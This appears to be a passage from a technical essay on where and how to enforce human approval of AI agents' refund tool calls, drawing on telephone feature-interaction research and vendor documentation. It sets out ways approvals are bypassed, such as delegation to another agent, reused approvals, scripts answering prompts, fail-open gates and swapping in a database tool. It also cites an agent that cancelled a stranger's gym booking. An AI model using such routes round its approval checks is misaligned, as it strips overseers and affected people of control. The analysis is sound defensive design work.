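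A common way to collect two approvals breaks this rule. The server asks Officer 1 and, only after a yes, asks Officer 2. If Officer 1 refuses a refund, it never reaches Officer 2, so no run has a no from Officer 1 and a yes from Officer 2. Officer 2 can also infer from being asked that Officer 1 agreed. This leak comes from the order of the questions, so it can happen even if both officers' screens are flawless. The server can prevent it by asking both officers at once and hiding their answers until it has both. If the officers' programs also have no connection to each other until the server has both answers, this is close to Mantel's simplest case.

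Even so, the rule guarantees only that the officers can disagree. If Officer 2 copies Officer 1 in 999 cases out of 1,000 and disagrees once, every combination of answers may still be possible. Possibilistic requirements don't limit how often each outcome happens, so a company that worries about copying has to measure how often its officers disagree.

The other rule is that a reviewer must not learn who made a request. The retailer might want this if the partner is an important customer and officers feel pressure to approve its requests. The approval page hides the names but shows that seven requests came in today. The support team's dashboard, which the officer can also open, shows that clerks submitted six. If all requests come from clerks or the partner, the officer can work out that one came from the partner.

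The subtraction is the same as in McCullough's example, but this case isn't strictly an instance of it. The approval page leaks information by itself, since a total of zero would show that the partner hadn't asked for anything. The officer may not need the dashboard, because an order number or the wording of a complaint can reveal the partner.

### Why most lost approvals have simpler causes

McCullough's example is usually the wrong comparison when two safe systems become unsafe together. In that example, each system meets its own requirement and the connection works as planned, but a secret still leaks. None of the retailer's four unapproved ledger changes that Tuesday happened this way. The analyst's edit bypassed the refund server, and the other three changes reached it from callers whose approvals there was no reason to trust.

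The cases where nobody asks, or where a script answers, are similar. The server's developers assumed that the client would ask a finance officer for approval, but no client guaranteed this. A theorem on information flow would not have helped them, because they needed to write down the assumption and find out which program, if any, was responsible for making it true.

Restrictiveness would not fix the problem of the analyst's database login, and it could interfere with a proper approval. If the officer's answer is secret from the clerk, a restrictive system can't let the clerk see whether the refund went through, because that would reveal the answer. A company whose approval rules don't restrict what anyone may learn can ignore these secrecy theorems.

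## Look for conflicts between features, as telephone engineers did

Developers can only write down an assumption that somebody has noticed. A developer who adds a "don't ask again" box to an approval prompt may not know that a colleague is adding delegation to the same harness. Telephone companies had the same problem with services such as call forwarding. The researchers who studied it left a simple method, which is to take the added functions two at a time and check whether each still does its job when the other is switched on.

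### Why telephone companies met the problem first

A feature is functionality added to a basic system, such as call forwarding or call waiting on a telephone line. According to *FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction* (Zave, 1999), features became possible in the 1960s, when computers began to control telephone switches. A feature interaction occurs when the presence of one feature changes how another behaves. Pamela Zave, a researcher at AT&T, spent many years studying the problems these interactions caused.

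Telephone features often interact because they all modify the same thing, a call between people. Developers usually built and tested each feature alone (Calder, Kolberg and colleagues, 2002, *Feature Interaction*), but customers could switch on several at once. These interactions have been a well-known problem since the early 1980s (*About Feature Interaction*, a page on Zave's site), and researchers began holding regular workshops on them in 1992. One switch of that era, the DMS-100, offered more than 800 features, which makes more than 319,600 pairs (800 × 799 / 2). Griffeth (1996), in *Making a Simple Interface Complex*, observed that a child can learn to use a plain telephone, but a telephone with many features is hard for an adult to understand.

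An approval prompt is a feature of a harness in the same sense, and so are the options around it, such as remembered approvals, automatic reviewers and retries.

In 1993 Cameron, Griffeth and colleagues published a benchmark of known interactions between telephone features so that researchers could compare their methods on the same cases. Three of its cases have close counterparts in approvals.

### Call screening and call forwarding

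Caller A has a screening feature that blocks calls to the numbers on a list, and C's number is on it. B forwards all calls to C. Then:

1. A dials B.
2. A's screening feature compares B's number with the list, doesn't find it, and lets the call through.
3. B's forwarding feature redirects the call to C.
4. C picks up, and A is talking to the barred number.

Both features worked as their developers intended. The screening feature checks the dialled number, on the assumption that the caller will reach that number. Calder and colleagues point out that screening fails if the network completes the call, and forwarding fails if it doesn't. *Evaluation of a State-Based Model of Feature Interactions* (Au and Atlee, 1997) describes a variant without B, in which A forwards their own phone to C and then dials their own number.

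For the retailer, a rule on a tool's name resembles screening, and delegation resembles forwarding. Suppose the marketing team's harness forbids `issue_refund`, but its agent may message the support agent over A2A. The marketing agent writes "Please refund order 4833, EUR 600", and the support agent issues the refund. The marketing harness checked a call to a messaging tool, which its rules allow. The variant without B also has a counterpart, since an agent that can't call the refund tool may still be able to write and run a script that calls it.

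The comparison has limits. Forwarding passes on the same call, but the support agent reads a message and chooses the tool and the amount itself, so the request can change on the way. Every call to C also ends at C's line, but a refund can enter the ledger without going through the refund tool, which is why complete mediation needed a search backwards from the ledger.

The two rules also protect different people. A's screening serves A, or whoever pays A's bill, while the refund policy serves the owner of the ledger, at the far end of the chain. In a closer match from Zave's list, C blocks calls from A, but B's forwarding feature replaces A's number with B's own, since B is responsible for the second half of the call. The call appears to come from B, so C's phone rings. On the partner path, the refund server similarly gets the support harness's login, so a rule in the server against refunds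 requested by the partner would never apply.

### One key with two meanings

A traveller uses a credit-card calling feature to phone their voice mail. Many voice mail systems use the "#" key as a command, but the credit-card feature treats it as an instruction to end the call and start another on the same card. When the traveller presses "#", they lose the connection. Telephones had only a few keys, and designers of different features gave the same key different meanings.

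The word "yes" is the overloaded signal in approvals. Suppose an agent asks a finance officer in a chat window, "Shall I write to the customer as well?" while an approval prompt for a €900 refund is still open, and the officer types "yes". If the harness takes the next message as the answer to the prompt, it will treat the officer's agreement to the email as approval of the refund.

On the telephone, the credit-card feature intercepted the "#", and the traveller noticed at once that the call had ended. If one "yes" counts for both questions, the person gets no such warning, because the email goes out as expected and so does the money. Of the common causes of feature interactions that Zave lists, internet technology alleviates only overloaded signals, because a message can carry the number of the question it answers. The person's reply must carry that number too, which a button click can do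 but a typed "yes" can't.

### A number that one side hides and the other displays

Number delivery shows the caller's number to the person being called, and number blocking hides it. If A has blocking and calls B, who has delivery, the network must either disclose the number A wanted to keep private or leave B's display blank. In Au and Atlee's model, blocking prevails because it replaces the number before the call leaves A's side.

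An email example from Zave shows how a disclosure can happen without either side choosing it. Bob writes to Alice through an anonymous remailer, which hides his address, then goes on holiday and sets an automatic reply. When Alice next writes to him, the remailer forwards her message to his real address, and the automatic reply goes straight to her from that address.

The equivalent conflict in approvals is between showing data and masking it. MCP recommends that clients show the user a tool's inputs, but a company may have a privacy feature that masks customer data on screens. The officer could end up approving a refund for an order they can't identify if the feature masks too much, or exposing a customer's name to other passengers on a crowded train if it masks too little.

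Unlike two telephone customers with opposite wishes, the retailer owns both features and can decide what the prompt should contain. It can include only some of the details. In one of the interactions that Zave considers good, a doctor phones patients from home, and instead of the home number they see one that the doctor uses only for medical work. Similarly, the prompt could show the order number and the amount but leave out the customer's name.

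### What causes the conflicts

The benchmark sorts its cases into three classes by cause. The telephone examples below come from the benchmark, and the matching approval examples come from the retailer.

| Cause | Telephone | Approvals |
|---|---|---|
| A feature's assumption no longer holds | The number dialled is not the number reached | A refund reaches the ledger without the tool that the rule names |
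| The network can't carry enough information | "#" means two things | A typed "yes" doesn't identify its question |
| Separate machines act at the same time | Two phones try to call each other back and both find the line busy | Two harnesses find the same approval unused and both use it |

The number-display case is easier to place in Zave's longer list of causes, which includes people with conflicting goals.

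The benchmark also groups its 22 numbered examples by how many users and network components they involve. The largest group, with eight examples, involves several of both. The retailer is in the same situation on the partner path, where no single team can inspect every program.

Au and Atlee used the benchmark to test a tool for finding interactions automatically. They described each feature as a state machine, combined the machines, and searched every state the combination could reach. The tool detected 11 of the 23 interactions (one of the numbered examples contains two). Of the three cases above, it found only the interaction between number delivery and blocking. Their notation could not express the credit-card case. The interaction between screening and forwarding was one of four cases that had to wait for another program, which would compare each feature's written assumptions with what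 happens in the combined system. Assume-guarantee reasoning requires the same comparison, and searching states cannot replace it if nobody has written the assumptions down.

### Fixed precedence

The simplest remedy is to rank the features. In Zave's example, a customer may have several treatments for a busy line, such as forwarding the call or offering voice mail. If every treatment has a priority, the switch applies the highest-priority treatment whose condition is met. Developers can then add a treatment without editing the others. Without priorities, they would have to change the old treatment's condition from E₁ to "E₁ and not E₂", where E₂ is the new treatment's condition, and make a similar change for every later addition.

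Precedence works only if the order is right. In one of Zave's examples, a subscriber has a feature that asks callers whether their call is urgent and disconnects those who say no. The subscriber also forwards calls from certain people because those calls should get through. If the urgency question comes first, a caller from that group who modestly says no is disconnected before reaching the forwarding feature.

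Within one harness, it is sensible to give rules that refuse an action priority over rules that require approval, and to give those priority over rules that allow it. A broad rule that allows a tool then can't cancel a narrow rule that requires approval for it. But one program has to know all the features and apply the ranking. A's screening and B's forwarding belong to different customers and may run on different switches. The marketing harness's rule and the support agent are separated in the same way.

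### Distributed Feature Composition

Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave published a more ambitious remedy in 1998, an architecture called Distributed Feature Composition. Each feature is a separate program, or box, and the network links the boxes into a chain for every call. Zave, in *From Architecture to Requirements*, a talk from 2003, gives a simplified version of the routing:

1. The network sends the call through the caller's feature boxes.
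2. It then sends the call through the boxes of the number dialled.
3. If one of these boxes changes the destination, the network continues with the boxes of the new number.
4. When no boxes are left, the phone rings.

A box that has nothing to do passes everything on unchanged, and no box needs information about which others are in the chain. In the screening example, the chain contains A's screening, then B's forwarding, then any features C has. If C blocks certain callers, that feature runs even though A dialled B. A's screening has already run, and the routing doesn't go back to it.

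The architecture worked in practice. When Zave gave the talk, a team of eight, with some contract programmers, was using it to build internet telephone services for customers within AT&T. According to *Distributed Feature Composition*, Zave's page on the architecture, a 2010 evaluation drew on 12 years of experience and two major systems. But AT&T controlled the routing in those systems. The retailer could route its own agents' calls through a similar chain, but it can't insert a box into the partner's network.

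### Rules for changing an address

Many interactions between telephone features start when one feature changes the caller's number or the destination. Zave therefore proposed three rules for such changes, based on ordering addresses from abstract to concrete. For example, a sales desk is more abstract than the person on duty there, who is more abstract than the phone on their desk.

- A feature on the receiving side never changes the caller's address.
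- A feature on the calling side may replace the caller's address only with a more abstract one.
- A feature on the receiving side may replace the destination only with a more concrete one.

The first rule fixes the case in which C blocks A, because A's number now stays on the call after B forwards it. The third rule prevents forwarding loops, such as the benchmark's example of two people who forward their phones to each other, where a call to either goes back and forth without ringing. If every forward must lead to a more concrete address, the call can't return to one it has already left. Agents that delegate to each other can loop in the same way, and a company could prevent this by ranking its agents and letting them delegate only downwards.

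The rules don't make A's screening work. If A calls a sales desk that forwards to C, the rules guarantee that features on A's side can't detect C's number, because C may want to keep it private. A block that C sets can work under these rules.

Zave stresses in *Ideal Address Translation* that every feature in the network has to follow the rules, but the features don't have to cooperate in any other way. Real networks often break these rules, for instance because they contain older features or connect to networks that nobody can vouch for. In that case, Zave advises enforcing the rules in part of the network and tracing which guarantees still hold elsewhere.

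### Detection and negotiation during a call

Other researchers had the network handle conflicts as they arose. In one approach, a program called a feature manager monitors each call and intervenes when features conflict. Some managers consult tables of which features may run together, so somebody has to supply the details of every new feature. A manager by Marples and Magill works without tables. When more than one feature tries to handle the same event, it treats this as a conflict, tries out the possible outcomes by rolling the call back, and picks one by precedence.

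In the other kind, the features negotiate. Each has a program that proposes outcomes and responds to counterproposals until all the programs accept the same outcome. Calder and colleagues expected much from negotiation, but they found only two industrial implementations of any run-time technique and no conclusive study of how well they worked.

Many run-time systems resolved a conflict by ending the call. The reviewers thought this might not be a bad solution, since losing a single call does little harm and a cleverer resolution could confuse the users. Refusing a refund also does little harm, because the agent can ask again. Rolling back is riskier with refunds than with calls. The retailer can reverse a ledger entry until the bank pays out in the morning, but after that it has to ask the customer to return the money. Negotiation is also of limited use. Two programs can agree on how long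 to wait for an answer, but neither has the authority to waive the finance officer's approval.

The reviewers wrote that, on a pessimistic reading, the problem was unresolved and the field had so far failed, but that the field understood the problem much better than before. Most researchers had tested their methods on interactions they already knew about, and few had tried them on a working network. The reviewers expected run-time methods to become more important as rival companies' services met for the first time on a live network. A later paper by Calder and four colleagues, *Hybrid solutions to the feature interaction problem* (2003), starts from the case where companies can't or won't exchange information about their features.

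The review also raised the question of who is responsible for making services from different companies work together, which is still open for phone apps. Thüm (2026), in *WIFI*, a set of lecture slides, recalls a baby monitor app that called a parent automatically. It had worked for months when an automatic update of Skype, on the same phone, added a yes-or-no question before every call. Presumably nobody was near the phone to press "yes". Thüm asks which of 3.5 million Android apps interact, where to document the interactions, and whom to blame.

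### Email, a system with no central operator

A telephone company owned its switches, but email programs come from many unconnected developers and share only a message format and a few transfer protocols. This makes email closer to MCP and A2A. Robert Hall of AT&T Labs first presented a study of email features in 2000. *A Case Study in Using ACL2 for Feature-Oriented Verification*, which reuses Hall's example, lists ten features, including forwarding, encryption, filtering, automatic replies and anonymous remailing.

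Ten email features make 45 pairs, and Hall's analysis found 27 interactions, not all of them harmful. Hall's most natural fixes for the harmful ones required changes to nine of the ten features, and developers could make those changes only after combining the features and finding the conflicts. Careful work on each feature alone would not have been enough, even in a system as old and familiar as email.

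Calder and Miller (2003), in *Generalising Feature Interactions in Email*, automated a similar analysis for a selection of these features. They wrote down what each feature should achieve, such as "a filter keeps out all messages from this sender", and had a program check whether it did so alone and then with each of the others. Checking all the pairs took one night. They didn't check groups of three because earlier evidence suggested that three features extremely rarely conflict when no two of them do.

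This makes pairs a reasonable place to start, though nobody seems to have shown that it also holds for approvals. The earlier case, in which a function in the partner's agent answers "yes" to the refund server's question, involves three features: elicitation, delegation and an automatic answer. A tester who had examined only delegation and automatic answers together would have found it.

### The pairwise check for approvals

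The first step is to list every feature that affects whether, when or by whom an approval happens. The retailer's list might look like this:

| Feature | What it does | Assumption behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Remembered approval | Reuses an earlier yes | Later calls resemble the first |
| Automatic approval | Lets a script or model answer | No rule requires a person's answer |
| Delegation | Passes a task to another agent | The other agent's rules are at least as strict |
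| Retry | Sends a failed call again | The first attempt had no effect |
| Timeout | Stops waiting for an answer | No answer will arrive later |
| Batching | Asks once about several calls | The person would answer each one alike |
| Headless run | Works with nobody present | No call needs a person |
| Second gate | Asks for approval in another program | The first gate's answer doesn't replace the second's |

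Eight features give 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 pairs. It is also worth pairing each feature with a second copy of itself, which adds eight more, since the forwarding loop arises from two copies of one feature. For each pair, the tester asks the same questions:

1. Does either feature make the other's assumption false?
2. Can one answer count for two questions?
3. Does either feature change or hide something that the other checks, such as the caller, the tool's name or the amount?
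4. If both can decide the same call, which decides first, and what happens if it reaches no decision?
5. What happens if an answer arrives late, twice or not at all?

The tester then compares the outcome with the six requirements of the refund policy. Many pairs will be harmless, and some interactions will be deliberate. Both belong in the record too, so that the next person doesn't mistake a deliberate interaction for a fault and try to fix it. Adding a ninth feature creates only nine new pairs, eight with the existing features and one with a second copy of itself.

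### Three pairs worked through

In these examples, the retailer has already changed its harnesses so that only finance officers can answer prompts for large refunds.

The first pair is remembered approval and delegation. At 14:00 an officer approves €900 for order 4812 in the support harness and ticks "don't ask again for this tool". At 15:00 the partner's agent requests €800 for order 4826. This request leads to a call to the same tool in the same harness, so no prompt appears. Delegation has made the assumption behind remembered approval false, because the later call comes from somebody else and concerns a different order.

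The refund breaks the matching and single-use requirements. If the developers limited the remembered approval to the same order and amount, the partner's request would produce a prompt, but a second refund of €900 for order 4812 would still go through without one. The company therefore has to turn off remembered approvals for large refunds. It can leave them on for small refunds without harm, because those need no approval.

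The second pair is timeout and retry. The gate waits ten minutes for an answer, and the harness sends a failed call again:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:00 | The harness requests €900 for order 4812, and prompt 1 appears on the officer's phone |
| 10:10 | The gate stops waiting, the harness tries again, and prompt 2 appears |
| 10:11 | The officer answers yes to prompt 1 |
| 10:12 | The officer takes prompt 2 for a reminder and answers yes again |

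If the gate accepts late answers, it pays out €1,800, and the run still meets all five safety requirements. A finance officer approved each refund separately, beforehand, within the hour, and for the right order and amount. The officer meant to approve one refund, but the written policy cannot express that two calls were attempts at the same refund.

A gate that rejects answers to expired prompts would ignore the 10:11 answer and pay once. Keeping the original request's number on the retry would be better still, because the officer could then see that both prompts concern the same refund.

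The third pair is headless run and timeout. The nightly job requests a large refund at 23:00, nobody answers, and the gate rejects the request at 23:10. This interaction is safe because no money leaves without approval, but the customer never gets the refund. A developer who gets complaints about stuck refunds may then make it unsafe by changing the timeout so that silence counts as approval.

The job could instead put large refunds on a list for the officer to review in the morning. Each approval should then trigger its refund straight away. If the officer approved a refund at 08:30 and the job entered it on its next run at 23:00, the approval would be fourteen and a half hours old, which breaks the one-hour limit.

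### Two approval systems in one program: OpenClaw and Codex

A second gate is no longer unusual. OpenClaw, an open-source agent program that people often control through chat apps, can use OpenAI's Codex as the harness for its agent. Both have their own approval systems. OpenClaw's *Codex native permissions and elicitations* documents which of them decides first:

1. Codex needs permission for an action and sends OpenClaw a permission request.
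2. If OpenClaw's policy covers the action, OpenClaw answers "allow" or "deny".
3. If the policy doesn't cover it, OpenClaw returns no decision. Codex doesn't treat this as permission, and turns to its own reviewer or to the user.

This settles the fourth question in the pairwise check. If two teams had each left the "no decision" case to the other, their system could easily have ended up treating no decision as "allow".

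In Codex's app-server approval modes, however, the connection that carries these requests to OpenClaw is off by default. An administrator who writes a strict policy in OpenClaw should first check that Codex passes on `permission_request` events. The first decision from either system also appears to be final, so a request doesn't need approval from both. If so, a broad "allow" in OpenClaw's policy would prevent a prompt that Codex would otherwise have shown.

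OpenClaw's developers have closed several of the gaps that the check looks for. A late answer can't confirm a request whose turn has ended or answer the next question in the queue. This prevents the problem with the officer's 10:11 reply in the timeout example. Silence and preselected answers never count as approval. If a form has more fields or choices than OpenClaw can display, OpenClaw declines it instead of truncating it, so nobody approves a question after seeing only part of it.

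When Codex marks a question from an MCP server as a request to approve a tool call, OpenClaw sends the question through its approval procedure. If the policy forbids the call or OpenClaw can't interpret the question, OpenClaw declines rather than treating the question as an ordinary form.

Two of the retailer's problems remain. If a user chooses "allow always", OpenClaw stores the approval for a limited time and applies it only to exactly the same input in the same session and folder. This is much stricter than matching only the tool's name, and it would stop the partner's €800 request from using the approval for €900. But a second, identical call for €900 on order 4812 would go through without a new prompt, breaking the single-use requirement.

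The other problem is the typed "yes". OpenClaw queues ordinary questions from MCP servers and accepts a button click or the next plain-text reply as the answer. The queue ties that reply to one question, so the same reply can't answer two. But OpenClaw has no way to establish which question the person had in mind, so an officer replying to something else in the chat could still answer the wrong one. For large refunds, the retailer would do better to accept only the button.

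## Choose where to enforce the approval

OpenClaw and Codex each have their own gate, so they need a rule for which decides first. The retailer has more freedom because it runs most of the programs between its staff and the ledger. It can put the gate in the harnesses, in a gateway, in the refund server or in the ledger itself. Only a gate in the ledger is on all five paths, but a gate also needs enough information to generate a sensible approval request and a way to send it to a finance officer.

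### What each place can find out

Suppose a support clerk's agent proposes a refund of €900 for order 4812. Different information is available at each point on the way to the ledger:

| | Harness | Gateway | Refund server | Ledger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is asking | The clerk | The harness's login, perhaps the clerk's | The caller's login | The refund server's login |
| Why | The whole conversation | Nothing | Nothing, unless the call includes a reason | Nothing, unless the entry includes a reason |
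| Order and amount | As proposed | As sent | As received | As entered |
| Earlier refunds on the order | Only if the agent looked them up | Only calls that went through it | Its own refunds | All refunds |

The first two rows explain why MCP's designers left consent to the host. Because the full conversation stays in the host, only the harness can show a customer's complaint next to the proposed refund without sending the complaint anywhere else. If a company has only one harness, it is also the easiest place to put the gate, because it already has a screen and a user.

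According to its overview page, Model Context Protocol (MCP) can't enforce its consent principles at the protocol level. The page says hosts "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool", but this "must" is in lower case, so it isn't binding like a capitalized MUST.

A company that relies on its harnesses has to set up the rule in each one and keep checking it, because the vendor can change how a harness behaves. For example, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from 14 August, new sessions on several plans would start in a mode that replaces routine user prompts with an automated check of tool calls. Users who had pinned another default kept it. Permission rules still apply before the automated check, except for allow rules broad enough to let any code run. A retailer with an explicit rule for `issue_refund` would therefore have kept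 its prompt, but one that had relied on Claude Code's default prompts could have lost it.

### One rule in a gateway

A gateway lets a company write the rule once for all its clients. Docker's gateway does this for agents that run in its sandboxes. Administrators write the rules in a policy language called Cedar, and the gateway refuses any tool call that no rule permits. Docker's *MCP policy reference* has an example that permits an expense tool for amounts up to 500, which is easy to adapt:

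```
permit (principal, action == MCP::Action::"invokeTool", resource)
when {
  resource.name == "issue_refund" &&
  context has args && context.args has amount_cents &&
  context.args.amount_cents <= 50000
};

@requireApproval("refund above EUR 500")
permit (principal, action == MCP::Action::"invokeTool", resource)
when {
  resource.name == "issue_refund" &&
  context has args && context.args has amount_cents &&
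  context.args.amount_cents > 50000
};
```

The first rule lets small refunds through, and the second makes the gateway ask for confirmation of large ones. If the amount is missing, neither rule matches and the gateway refuses the call. A team could instead permit everything and add a `forbid` rule for amounts above €500, but then a call with no amount would go through because the `forbid` rule wouldn't match.

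The answer the gateway gets is of limited use, however. Its prompt names the tool and gives the reason from the rule but leaves out the arguments, so an officer asked about a "refund above EUR 500" wouldn't see the order or the amount. The gateway also sends the prompt back to the client that made the call, so on the support path the clerk would get it instead of the officer. Docker describes this as confirmation within the session, not as a separate approval workflow.

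Coverage also depends on configuration. A harness that connects directly to the refund server bypasses the gateway, so the server should accept connections only from the gateway. According to Docker's *MCP access policies*, the gateway permits all of a user's MCP activity if policy enforcement isn't active for that user.

### The resource owner's case

The refund server gets every call to the refund tool, whichever harness or gateway sent it, and can look up the order before requesting approval. But its developers have to build the approval step and a way to send requests to the finance officer, and every other server that can write to the ledger needs an approval step too.

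Others would put the decision with whoever owns the money or data. *Approval is not oversight* (2026), by the company Unless, argues for setting limits in advance and enforcing them where the action happens. The company sells customer-service agents and presents its own product as the answer, but its example is a good one. Someone asked an agent to book a gym class. The gym's booking interface didn't check whether a caller was entitled to cancel a reservation, so the agent cancelled the place of the first person on the waiting list and moved its user up.

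A prompt in the user's harness might not have helped, because the user wanted the place and someone else was harmed. The gym could have protected its customers with a check in its own system. The retailer is in the same position on the partner path, where the person who would see the prompt works for another company and may want the refund to go through.

Enforcing the approval in the ledger also has drawbacks. Many companies buy their ledger software and can't easily change it. A faulty rule there could stop every refund at once, including those that employees enter by hand. The ledger also has the least information about the request, so the programs before it would have to send it the reason for the refund and the name of the person who asked.

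### How far the end-to-end argument supports the last place

The classic argument for checking at the end comes from network design. In *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*, Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984) argued that some functions can work completely and correctly only with the help of the applications at the ends of a communication system. They added that a partial version inside the network may still improve performance.

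Their main example is a program that has to copy a file from computer A to computer B without damage:

1. A reads the file from its disk and hands it to the network.
2. The network carries it to B in packets.
3. B writes it to its own disk.
4. B reads the file back from the disk, computes a checksum and sends the checksum to A.
5. A compares it with the checksum of the original. If they differ, A starts again.

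The disk can misread the file, either computer can garble it while copying, and the network can lose a packet. A perfectly reliable network would prevent only the last of these failures, so A and B would still need steps 4 and 5. With those steps in place, the network's reliability affects only how often A has to start again.

One network at M.I.T. checked packets on each hop between gateways, and programmers assumed that this made transfers reliable. But nothing protected the data inside a gateway, and one faulty gateway swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes. The errors damaged some of an operating system's source files, and their owners had to compare them by hand with old printouts.

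The analyst's edit on that Tuesday was a similar failure. No check in the harness, the gateway or the refund server could have caught it, because the amount was still correct when it passed through them. A check in the ledger that compared each new or changed entry with the officer's approval would have caught it.

So the argument favours a final check in the ledger, but less directly than it may seem. It supports moving functions out of the communication system, which here means MCP, A2A and arguably the gateway. The harness, the refund server and the ledger are all outside that system. Clark later observed with Blumenthal, in *The end-to-end argument and application design*, that the original argument does not cover how to arrange the parts outside the network.

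Whether a check is end-to-end also depends on what counts as an end. Clark and Blumenthal recall that the real ends of a telephone call are the people. For an approval, the ends are the finance officer and the ledger. If the ledger checks only a field saying "approved", and the harness fills in that field, the check happens at the last step but isn't end-to-end, because it relies on a program in the middle. The officer's decision has to reach the ledger in a form that the programs in between can't forge or change.

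By this argument, the caller should identify duplicates. A network can discard packets that it has accidentally sent twice. But if an application repeats a request after a timeout, the network can't distinguish the repeat from a new request, so Saltzer and colleagues leave that check to the application. Likewise, the ledger can't recognize a retry unless the harness keeps the original request's number.

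Clark and Blumenthal propose replacing "end-to-end" with "trust-to-trust". On this view, a function belongs wherever a program can be trusted to perform it, and the people who rely on the function decide whom to trust. That place can be in the middle, as when people let their mail provider filter spam, partly because it can compare messages sent to many recipients. They also note that one party's end can be another's middle. The partner may trust its own complaints agent completely, but the retailer's finance department has no reason to.

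By this standard, a gate in the refund server is nearly as good as one in the ledger if the retailer runs the server and nothing else can write refunds. But the retailer's policy also covers refunds that employees type into the ledger by hand, so the ledger is the better place for the gate.

Earlier checks are still useful for speed. If a network loses one packet in a hundred, a file of 100 packets arrives complete only about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37), so resending lost packets along the way saves time. Similarly, the support harness can immediately show a clerk that €900 will need finance approval. If that message is wrong or missing, the clerk loses some time but no money leaves the company.

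### When the client can't ask the user

A gateway or server that asks for approval through the client depends on the client's ability to show the question. According to Model Context Protocol's *Class MetaKeys*, a page about the C# developer kit, servers MUST NOT infer this ability from a client's earlier requests. A client that could show a prompt at noon may be running without a user at 23:00. When the client can't show the question, the gate has to either allow the action (fail open) or block it (fail closed), and vendors have made different choices.

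Couchbase, a database company, has an MCP server that lets agents read and change documents. An administrator can list the tools that need confirmation, and the list is empty by default. The server requests confirmation through elicitation. If the client doesn't support elicitation, the tool runs without confirmation, according to Couchbase's *Elicitation / Confirmation for Tool Calls*. This keeps the server usable in simple clients, but an administrator may test the setting in a client that shows the prompt and never learn that a colleague's client skips it.

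The manual also warns that the setting applies to tools, not actions. If only `delete_document_by_id` is on the list, an agent can delete the same document with `run_sql_plus_plus_query` without anyone being asked to approve it. The retailer's agent could likewise use its database tool to get around approval on its refund tool. Couchbase's read-only mode protects better because it loads only tools classed as read-only.

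Spring AI Playground is an application in which users build tools, chat with an agent and offer the tools to other programs over MCP. Each tool has one approval setting, either required or disabled. According to Spring AI Community's *Human-in-the-Loop Approval*, the application treats anything except an explicit acceptance as a refusal, including a closed dialog, a lost connection, two minutes without a response in the chat and a client that doesn't support elicitation. After a refusal in the chat, the application tells the model not to retry the call.

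The playground also applies its approval rule to tools from outside servers, which may have no approval step of their own. It wraps the outside tool and offers the wrapped version under the same setting. When an agent calls the wrapped tool, the playground asks for approval before contacting the outside server, so a refused call never leaves the machine. A program that connects directly to the outside server bypasses the wrapper.

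Docker's gateway also refuses the call if the client can't show the question, the user declines, or an error occurs. It refuses any call that needs approval from inside its `code-mode` tool, because the tool can't pass a question to the user.

| | Couchbase | Spring AI Playground | Docker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place of the gate | Tool server | Chat program and its built-in server | Gateway |
| Client can't ask | Runs the tool | Refuses | Refuses |
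| The rule can depend on | Tool name | Tool | Tool name, annotations and arguments |
| The question shows the arguments | Not documented | Yes, by default | No |

Failing closed doesn't guarantee that a person answered. Spring AI Community promises that no caller can run a protected tool without a human's acceptance, but a script can accept too. The example client in Model Context Protocol's *Multi-Round-Trip Results*, a page for Ruby developers, does so in a single line. Docker is more careful, warning that an autonomous client can answer by program and that the mechanism doesn't separate the duties of requester and approver. It advises administrators to use `forbid` for anything that must never run.

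If the refund server had asked about every large refund on Tuesday through elicitation, failing closed would have stopped the nightly job's €900 refund, and failing open would have let it through. The clerk who approved €700 in the support harness would presumably have approved it again, and the result for the partner's €800 would have depended on who or what answered for the partner. The analyst's edit didn't involve the refund server. Of the €10,500 that went out without an officer's prior approval, failing closed was certain to stop only €900.

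It would also have left a customer without a refund. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, advises developers with servers behind its gateway to provide a fallback for clients without elicitation, such as default values or skipping the operation. A default of "approved" would let the operation proceed without human approval. For refunds, a list that a finance officer reviews in the morning is a better fallback.

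### The cost of stacked gates

Putting a gate everywhere avoids the choice but multiplies the prompts. If the harness, the gateway and the refund server each require approval for the same refund, somebody has to answer three prompts, and thirty large refunds a day produce ninety. People may then stop reading them, a problem that Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue.

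Anthropic's announcement of the new default includes the most detailed figures on this. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts probably concern harmless commands, as Anthropic acknowledges, so the figure doesn't by itself show that people are careless. To test whether they are, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Once per session, the text of a prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, which could not run.

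The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, and the rest follows by subtraction:

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

If every command had needed approval from both the person and the automated check, 943 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89.6%) would have been stopped, six more than with the automated check alone. A second check can therefore add very little, even when it works differently from the first.

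Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This is consistent with fatigue, but each tester got just one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people. Unless the timing was random, those who got through 50 prompts may have been clicking faster from the start. The testers had none of their own work at stake, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the automated check. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that confirmation fatigue is real but points to the 11% that the check missed. Willison also wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about resistance to malicious instructions hidden in content.

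Too many prompts can also lead users to remove the approval step. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have turned permission checks off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks bypassed.

Some evidence suggests that people pay more attention to other kinds of question. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. Plans differ from command prompts in many ways, and a rejection may just mean that the user wants something changed. Still, this result suggests giving the finance officer one prompt for each large refund, with the order, the amount and the reason, and no prompts for small ones. An automated check could screen requests before they reach the officer, but under the retailer's policy it couldn't replace the officer. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production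 systems.

### Asking only once

Two gates don't have to mean two prompts if the second can establish that the first has already asked. Spring AI Playground has a rule for this. Its chat program calls tools through an MCP connection to the playground's own built-in server, and both have a gate:

1. The model proposes a call to a protected tool.
2. The chat program shows a dialog, and the user approves.
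3. The chat program sends the call to the built-in server.
4. The server's gate compares the client information in the call with the name of the playground's own internal client.
5. If they match, the gate skips its question and runs the tool. If they don't, it asks through elicitation.

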